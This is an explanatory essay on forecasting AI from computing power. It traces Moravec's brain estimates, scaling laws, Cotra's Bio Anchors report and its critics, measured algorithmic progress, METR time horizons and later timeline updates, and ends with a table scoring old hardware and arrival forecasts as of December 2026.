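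Researchers have since tried to build the missing scale. Albanie, who works on testing AI systems, took part in a project with Epoch AI that combined results from many exams into one score, much as psychologists derive a general factor from intelligence tests. The research group METR times skilled people on tasks, then estimates the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, called its task time horizon. At a 50% success rate, the longest measured horizon rose from roughly five minutes in early 2024 to almost five hours in late 2025, with wide error bars. Unlike the loss, this scale expresses ability in terms of human working time. But METR plots its results against release dates, so the trend does not separate the effect of computation from that of other improvements over those years.

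### Moravec rediscovered

GPT-3 did more than the scaling papers to revive the old argument. It could translate, answer questions and imitate a style after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern responded in 2020 with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argued that once researchers have a design that can absorb more data and computation, such as the Transformer, more sophisticated behavior will follow mainly from making networks larger, because such behavior is the easiest way for a network to keep reducing its error.

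Gwern once thought Moravec's reasoning resembled numerology, but came to regard him as the person who had been right while others weren't paying attention. Gwern's essay goes well beyond the measurements by Kaplan and colleagues, which had shown that loss falls. Gwern was betting on what the falling loss would lead to.

Albanie changed his mind in early 2021, when a simple system beat the specialized computer vision networks he had spent months designing at Oxford. It won because its makers had used far more compute to train it. Soon afterwards he found Moravec's 1976 essay and the 1998 article. By his account, many senior engineers had a similar experience in 2025, when language models began fixing their code. He thinks each of them had to see it happen in a field they knew too well to be easily impressed. That explains why an argument available since 1976 persuaded so few people. Such accounts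 should be read with some care, though, because engineers whose problems did not yield to scale have no comparable story to tell.

Epoch AI gave a more measured verdict in the paper on its GATE model. It considered the forecasters' claim bold, because cleverly designed programs might have reached general intelligence without huge amounts of computation, and wrote that the success of deep learning "has partially validated" it. Epoch AI counts the scaling laws as further support. The support is only partial because Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom estimated running compute, while Kaplan and Hoffmann measured the effect of training compute. The laws support the general claim that more computation produces better results, but they don't show whether a retina is a good yardstick for a brain.

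On one point, Epoch AI is too generous to Moravec, whose 1976 essay gave ten years as the time machine vision would need to match human vision. Epoch AI says the essay implied about 40 years, or around 2016, and calls that prediction remarkably accurate. The 40-year figure assumes that computing power doubles every two years, since a 1.6-millionfold gap is just over 20 doublings.

After a long silence, Moravec agreed in April 2026 to an interview that Gwern (2026) thought would appear in *New York* magazine. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that month, describes him as retired, 77 years old, and spending much of the day talking to ChatGPT. He thought AI was broadly following the course he had predicted and would not take much longer.

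Moravec also admitted that he had made a large mistake in not taking neural networks seriously in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton was developing them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec had expected advanced AI to consist of custom-built modules with abilities that people had programmed. He compared neural networks to a cargo cult, whose followers build a bamboo control tower and wait for planes, because the networks' designers were imitating a structure they did not understand. As Huxiu points out, critics had used much the same reasoning against Moravec.

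In 1998 Moravec described learning programs overtaking hand-built ones, but he expected robot makers to assemble the software piece by piece over decades. This mistake did little damage to his forecast. He could be wrong about how the software would arrive and still be roughly right that it would, provided some method could turn computation into ability. By McCarthy's estimate, finding that method would have taken 1.7 Einsteins, but Moravec thought it had been close at hand.

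### Running short of text

Hoffmann's correction made text as important as computation, and the supply of text is harder to increase. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use in training. They expected language models to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

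The scaling laws lead to a similar estimate. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a network of 15 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times what xAI used for Grok 4 in July 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training run would use that much around the beginning of 2028. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller network on more text, so they reach the limit on text sooner.

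Beyond that point the formula implies diminishing returns, because with D fixed at 300 trillion, the data penalty stays at about 0.036 however large the network grows. Developers can fill part of the gap with model-generated text. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether such synthetic data can fully replace human writing. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can then discard the mistakes.

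### Practice and longer thought

Reinforcement learning, which has accounted for much of the growth since 2024, also relies on checkable problems. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used this method to train o1, released in September 2024, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

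Unlike Kaplan's scaling results, these measure the share of problems solved, which is much closer to what people want from a machine than the loss on a text. But they apply to one type of problem, and they flatten out. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods. Performance followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. They could predict the result of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from the early part of the curve. Different methods leveled off at different heights, after which more compute brought almost no improvement.

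The earlier scaling law related one kind of computation to one measure of error. By 2026 a developer could spend the same budget on a larger network, more text, more practice or longer answers, each of which has its own scaling curve. Nobody has published a single formula that covers all of them. A forecaster can therefore learn less about a 2026 model from its training compute alone than was possible with GPT-3.

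### Is scaling enough?

Whether scaling is enough is arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AI, according to Sarma and colleagues. Those who think it is enough point out that the laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that no one has given a principled reason for them to fail at a particular size. They add that the systems of the 2010s each did one thing, while a single language model can write code, discuss a diagnosis and solve mathematical problems.

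The critics mostly accept the scaling curves but deny that scaling leads to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that models trained to predict the next token lack an internal model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He proposes training networks to predict abstract descriptions of what they observe instead. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce fluent language from patterns in text without understanding it. If either criticism is right, a model's loss could fall to its lowest possible value without the model gaining the abilities that general intelligence requires.

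Experiments gave the critics some support. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took school arithmetic problems that language models answered well and changed the names and numbers, and scores fell. When they added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, some models' accuracy dropped by as much as 65%, which suggests that those models had not understood the problems.

That evidence is old, because it covers models from before the shift to reinforcement learning or from its start. Their successors have done far better on much harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines, o1 scored about 8%, while Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37% when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026.

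A stronger version of the criticism is that present systems cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent better ones, so human researchers would have to find the next paradigm. The best evidence would be how much AI research the systems already do by themselves, but Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on this belong to the AI companies.

Developers achieved the higher exam scores by training bigger networks on more text and by adding reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and the use of tools, so the scores do not show that the believers in scale were simply right. A critic can fairly say that predicting the next token was insufficient, as critics had expected. A believer can reply that each addition was another way to turn computation into results, as Sutton had recommended. The disagreement is partly about what to call these additions.

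A compute-based forecast can hold under either description, provided that people keep finding new methods of this kind before the old ones level off. The scaling laws do not guarantee this, since each describes one method while it works. Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more do better on unfamiliar problems or only on problems like those they were trained on. They add that designing a test to distinguish the two is an unsolved problem.

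## The Bio Anchors forecast of 2020 and its successors

The scaling laws had not given forecasters a target, and in July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took one from biology. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model". She defined this as a single AI model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based on economic effect, but she thought a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to have that effect.

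Moravec had estimated when a cheap computer could run a program as capable as a brain. Cotra's forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates, for each year, the probability that someone could afford to train such a program.

### Carlsmith's brain estimate

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He relied most on counting the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. A computer may need many operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, so the range he found plausible extends from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

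He gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, because nobody was sure how much computation a full imitation of the retina takes and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, as Sandberg had objected in 1998. He used physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how much it can compute. He only briefly discussed the fourth method, which was based on how much information the brain moves around.

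Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The brain estimates of Moravec (10¹⁴) and Kurzweil (2 × 10¹⁶) both fall inside his main range. That range is slightly wider than the one Bostrom gave in 1998, despite two more decades of neuroscience.

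In 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the largest supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷, so machines within Carlsmith's range already existed. He warned that this did not mean human-level AI was close, because training a system takes far more computation than running it.

### From a brain to a training run

For a network the size of a brain, Cotra estimated training compute with a formula. With her central values for the constants, it is:

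**training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8**

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. She set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of weights, about 3 × 10¹⁴, which she derived from the usual ratio of operations to weights in existing networks. The last part of the formula, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of training examples, about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ for a network of this size.

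H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, while one that writes novels might get it only when the book is finished. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible.

She based her case for a long horizon on evolution. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. People learn from far fewer examples, probably because natural selection favored animals that learn well. Selection could favor one way of learning over another only after animals had lived and reproduced, and developers who want the same ability might need similarly long trials.

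She also gave reasons to expect shorter trials. Human teachers can immediately reward behavior that will bring benefits later, people can break long decisions into short steps of reasoning, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. When she modeled a mixture of short and long skills, the average horizon was either 15 minutes or 4.4 years, depending on one parameter that nobody had measured.

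Cotra therefore divided the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons. The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds:

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Her own median for the medium horizon, calculated from probability distributions for all the inputs, is somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴. She added three other biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight according to how likely she thought it was to be right:

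| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
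| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. She then ruled out very low requirements. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and she argued that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. This adjustment raised the median lifetime estimate from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Her argument depends on companies being able to predict what a larger training run will produce, and few could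 do that in 2020.

For evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they would have performed 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds. That is about 30 times the total implied by Moravec's figure for evolution's survival experiments, although the two calculations have almost nothing in common.

The genome anchor comes from the observation that evolution searched among compact genomes, not among all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so a model might need only that many weights, each used millions of times per subjective second. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network soon. She calculated that if learning took as little computing power as this anchor implies, someone could train a model to pick up new video games as fast as a person for under $3 million, compared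 with about $200 million by her main formula. Nobody had done it, which she counted as evidence against the genome anchor.

DeepMind's later rule of 20 training tokens per weight allows a rough check on the short-horizon figure. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Training it would take about 10³¹ FLOP, the same as Cotra's median, but that much text is 20 times the estimated usable stock of public human writing. In her framework, computation is the main obstacle and developers can get whatever data they need.

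### From a requirement to a date

Cotra turned these figures into a date by extending three trends, which Epoch AI summarizes in a guide to her report. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation required every two to three years, also up to a limit. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

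Cotra expected faster growth until 2025, when the largest training run would cost $1 billion and a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so her five-year forecast of physical compute was close.

Combining the requirement with the trends gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Someone who accepted her whole method could still disagree with her by decades. She also published a conservative and an aggressive version, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their probabilities for 2036 as 2% and 45%, compared with 18% for her best guess.

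### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that figures taken from the brain do not constrain when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, will arrive. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, starting with Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky read Moravec as predicting human-level AI in about 2010, but others disputed that reading.

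Yudkowsky made an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can run on 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy differently. He thought they also use computation differently, so comparing their operations per second is no better a way to forecast AI. In his view, the computation AI needs depends on how well people understand how to build it, and the brain's computing speed can't be used to predict how fast that understanding will improve.

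Yudkowsky also expected discoveries too large to treat as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compares such discoveries to aviation, where something impossible in 1900 was possible by 1920. Yudkowsky thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He therefore considered Cotra's date too late whether or not deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was the right approach.

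Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that much of the essay attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. She had estimated how much computing power one brute-force route to AI would take, and finding a route that needed less would only bring the date forward. Epoch AI similarly describes her question as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI might arrive. This defense is only partly convincing. Karnofsky also called the method the biggest input into his own expectations, apart from his trust in other people's judgment, so readers had good reason to treat its median as a prediction.

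The researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computation. AI progress depends on computing power, researchers' work and time, but computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that were previously too slow. A forecaster who can model only one input carefully should therefore choose the one that changes most. Shulman thought Moravec's approach had held up fairly well given how hard the problem was, even though the end of Dennard scaling had surprised Moravec.

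A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a slowly growing research community can still make large discoveries, because knowledge accumulates even when the number of researchers does not grow. Determining whether hardware or software contributes more requires measuring their effects separately.

Paul Christiano, who had advised on Cotra's report, described chess experiments that tried to do this. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more for matching 1995 performance. But no practical amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 program up to the level of modern ones, so software looks far more important for reaching current performance. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest in the second case,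 because 2020 methods might never reach human-level AI at any affordable cost.

So far events have supported Yudkowsky's view of the date more than his reason for it. Alexander found that the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky described had not appeared by February 2026. Models' abilities jumped around 2024 because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but both methods build on the kind of network Cotra had in mind.

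### The growth rate that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared forecasts by Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Alexander, the forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The figures below are annual growth rates. Alexander does not give the assumed growth in physical compute, but it can be calculated from the other two figures in its column.

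| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from the length of training runs, which the forecasters left out. The single figure of 3.6 simplifies Cotra's forecast, since she expected faster growth than that up to 2025 and slower growth afterwards.

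Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. The time to close it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth rate:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as assumed | 22 | 2042 |
| 4.7-fold, correcting only physical compute | 18 | 2038 |
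| 8.3-fold, correcting only algorithmic progress | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, correcting both | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast date nine years earlier. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's more elaborate model, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from different years until they matched AlexNet. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation than AlexNet had used in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Katja Grace's older study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

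Cotra then assumed slower algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative task that nobody has yet accomplished. The adjustment was reasonable, but the rate measured later was faster than theirs. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of her error in algorithmic progress, and the rest comes from the gap between their rate and the later one.

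Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and gives a similar estimate, algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

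| Source | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 8 months (range 2 to 22) | 2.8-fold (range 1.5 to 64) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 7 months | 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI's more recent best guess | 4 months | 10-fold |

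Even the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' range is faster than Cotra assumed. But the range is very wide, and a forecaster who used tenfold progress a year would predict that the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in less than eight years.

Alexander attributes the difference to the tasks used to measure progress. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already made most of the possible reductions in computing power, while the hardest tasks left more room for improvement.

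Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress for the medium-horizon anchor also now looks much too low. She allowed at most a thousandfold improvement by 2100. At a threefold improvement each year, researchers would reach that limit in a little over six years, by late 2026, although savings measured on language models may not carry over fully to a transformative task.

Some readers noticed these problems early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's algorithmic forecast depended on one paper about image recognition, though he focused more on her assumption that Moore's law would continue. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn revised several inputs, including algorithmic progress, and got a median of 2036. He also objected that Cotra had used fixed values for important trends instead of ranges, which would have spread her probabilities more widely, including toward earlier dates. Cotra moved her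 own median to about 2040 that year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet to his own views and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people were probably starting from an intuition and choosing numbers to match it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Crox's recalculation partly addresses Yudkowsky's objection, because the new growth rates came from measurements, but the computing requirement still came from Cotra's judgment about which biological comparison to trust.

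### Did the anchors hold up?

Nobody can check the requirement until someone builds transformative AI, but the anchors can be compared with training runs so far. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 were equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of her short-horizon median. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest run will reach the short-horizon median around mid-2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030.

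Cotra's "horizon" is how long a developer waits for feedback during training, while METR's "task time horizon" is the length of task a finished system can complete. Alexander confuses the two when he says he thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of AGI. Language models learned to do such tasks mainly from feedback on single tokens, then from practice on problems with checkable answers. That is some evidence for Cotra's suggestion that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, which would make the anchors that assume less training compute more plausible.

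Alexander also notes that the choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected. The very low and very high anchors roughly cancel out, and using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. He leaves open whether this shows that the method worked or that Cotra was lucky.

### Adding feedback from AI research

Cotra assumed that AI would not affect the pace of algorithmic progress, whereas Davidson's 2023 model lets AI speed it up. As systems take over more research, methods improve faster, which makes the next systems more capable. According to Alexander, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043 while largely keeping Cotra's growth rates. He considers the feedback a minor reason for today's earlier forecasts because, in his view, it had barely begun by early 2026.

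In Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025, spending also responds to results. Investors decide how much to spend according to what they expect to earn, whereas Cotra had assumed that spending would double every two years up to a limit. The model has three connected parts. The first calculates effective compute from investment and technical progress, the second turns effective compute into the share of work that AI can do, and the third calculates what this automation adds to the economy. A richer economy can invest more in chips, which leads to more automation.

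The step from effective compute to automation remains the most uncertain. GATE lets users choose how much effective compute full automation requires, so it is better suited to exploring the consequences of an assumption than to finding the right figure. Errors also compound through the model's feedback. If a user assumes that AI can automate too much work early on, the simulated economy grows too fast and spending on chips is too high.

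### Replacing the brain with a trend in abilities

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, based its compute requirement on the performance of AI systems. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version of its model, the group used METR's task time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Alexander reports that the group expected serious self-improvement to begin at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though METR's figures may not translate directly into real work.

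A simplified version shows how the conversion works. METR's longest measured time horizon doubled roughly every four months from early 2024 to late 2025, reaching almost five hours. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute rose about 2.2-fold during each four-month doubling. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. At the same rates, that would require about 50 times as much effective compute and take about 20 months, until mid-2027. In Cotra's units, that level of compute is around 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, close to her short-horizon median and thousands of times less than her medium-horizon median. If each doubling took seven months instead, the horizon would reach a working month in late 2028.

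This approach has a clear advantage over a brain estimate, because forecasters can check the trend every few months. But they still have to decide how long a horizon is enough, and nobody knows whether a system that completes month-long programming tasks in a test could replace programmers in a company.

The trend in time horizons also depends on computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate. Both families predate most of the growth in reinforcement learning, so the slope may differ for newer systems. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that compute and methods will keep improving at their recent pace.

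AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

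Their main evidence in November was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Davidson had modeled this feedback. An estimate of it can move a forecast by years even when the trend in computation has not changed, and it is harder for outsiders to check than a chip price or a test score.

### When compute growth slows

All these models depend on how long developers can keep increasing training compute. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electric power to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Larger runs would require new power plants, faster connections between distant data centers and many more chip factories, which all take years to build however much money is available.

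*Slowdown After 2028* argues that, starting sometime between 2027 and 2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly, so a gain that recently took about six years would take 20 to 25. Epoch AI's cost figures imply a similar slowdown. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which improves 1.49-fold a year, and each tenfold increase would take about four times as long as it does now.

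Forecasters have predicted a slowdown in compute growth too early before. Epoch AI once published a projection that assumed growth would eventually slow to the pace of Moore's law. Its median estimate for the largest training run of 2025 was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its upper estimate was 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than three times the upper estimate. But that error is weaker evidence against a slowdown now that capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year.

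The effect on the date depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2028, after which budgets stop growing:

| After 2028 | Annual growth in effective compute | Twelve orders of magnitude closed |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10.7-fold | 2032 |
| Only physical compute slows | 4.5-fold | 2034 |
| Algorithmic progress slows in proportion | 2.1-fold | 2040 |

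Algorithmic progress might slow because researchers need computation for experiments, as Moravec had found in the 1970s. But it might continue or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* studies the possible delay from a compute slowdown, using OpenAI's spending on compute from 2018 to 2025 and the company's projections to 2030.

If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, its milestones will arrive before such a slowdown can delay them. Shulman had considered the other case, in which rapid growth ends before AI arrives, and argued that the chance of it arriving in any given year should then fall.

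## Which of the old forecasts turned out wrong

Most of the dates that Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom forecast for hardware have passed, but most of their dates for AI itself have not. The main exception is an early forecast in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, where Moravec (1978) expected "truly smart machines by 2010". The table shows how the forecasts stood in December 2026.

| Forecaster | Part of the forecast | Due | Result |
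|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Hardware: a brain's computing power for $1 million | 1986 | Missed by up to 18 years |
| Moravec, 1978 | Arrival: truly smart machines | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware: 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware: 10¹³ for $1,000 | 2030 | Met in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | Before 2030 | Met in 2018 or 2025, depending on precision |
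| Moravec, 1998 | Amount needed: 10¹⁴ | – | Untestable so far |
| Moravec, 1998 | Arrival: human-like robots | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | Hardware: 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | 2010 | Missed by three years |
| Kurzweil | Hardware: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2020–2023 | Missed, still about 90-fold short |
| Kurzweil | Amount needed: 2 × 10¹⁶ | – | Untestable so far |
| Kurzweil | Arrival: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
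| Bostrom | Hardware: 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom | Hardware: 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Bostrom | Amount needed: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | – | Untestable so far |
| Bostrom | Arrival: superintelligence | 2033 | Not yet due |

Nobody can test these amounts until a human-level AI exists, but language models provide some evidence. They perform about two operations per weight for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, that is 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Fluent language therefore takes less computing power than any of the three allowed for a whole mind. But GPT-3 fell far short of people in most other ways, so this doesn't show that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough for human-level AI.

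AI in December 2026 is very uneven. It proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and often finishes programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Robots are much less capable, and Gwern wrote in 2026 that robotics "remains confined to the factory". Language models can pass for people in short chats, but the rules of Kurzweil's bet require two-hour interviews.

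### Machines and prices

In April 2004 Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations per second. In his 1988 book he had forecast that speed for $10 million by 2010. In 2010 the US Air Force built a machine called Condor, mostly from PlayStation 3 consoles, for about $2 million. Its peak speed was about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, five times Moravec's later, higher estimate for the brain. China's Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest computer that November, cost $88 million and reached 2.6 × 10¹⁵ on the standard benchmark, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ for each $10 million.

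In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says Moravec was almost exactly right about when a supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second, and gives the actual year as 2008. But the record passed 10 trillion in 2002, and IBM's Roadrunner reached a quadrillion in 2008.

Graphics cards provide the test for the $1,000 forecasts. A blog post from the Foresight Institute (2009) shows how fast they were catching up. Its writer had expected a $1,000 machine on Moravec's scale around 2020, but found that a couple of trillion operations per second already cost about $500. At that price, 10¹³ cost about $2,500 and 10¹⁴ about $25,000. The cards below are all Nvidia's, with launch prices and peak speeds:

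| Card | Year | Price | Speed with 32-bit numbers | Speed with 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | – |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | $999 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The GTX 1080 Ti was the first single-chip card under $1,000 to pass 10¹³, 13 years before the date Moravec gave in 1988 for a personal computer. The date for 10¹⁴ depends on precision, the number of binary digits that store each number. With 16-bit numbers, the RTX 2080 Ti reached 10¹⁴ in 2018. With 32-bit numbers, the $999 card of 2025 reached only a little over half of that. But Moravec wrote in 1998, and by Gwern's conversion $1,000 then is worth about $2,200 now, enough to buy the RTX 5090, which does reach 10¹⁴ with 32-bit numbers.

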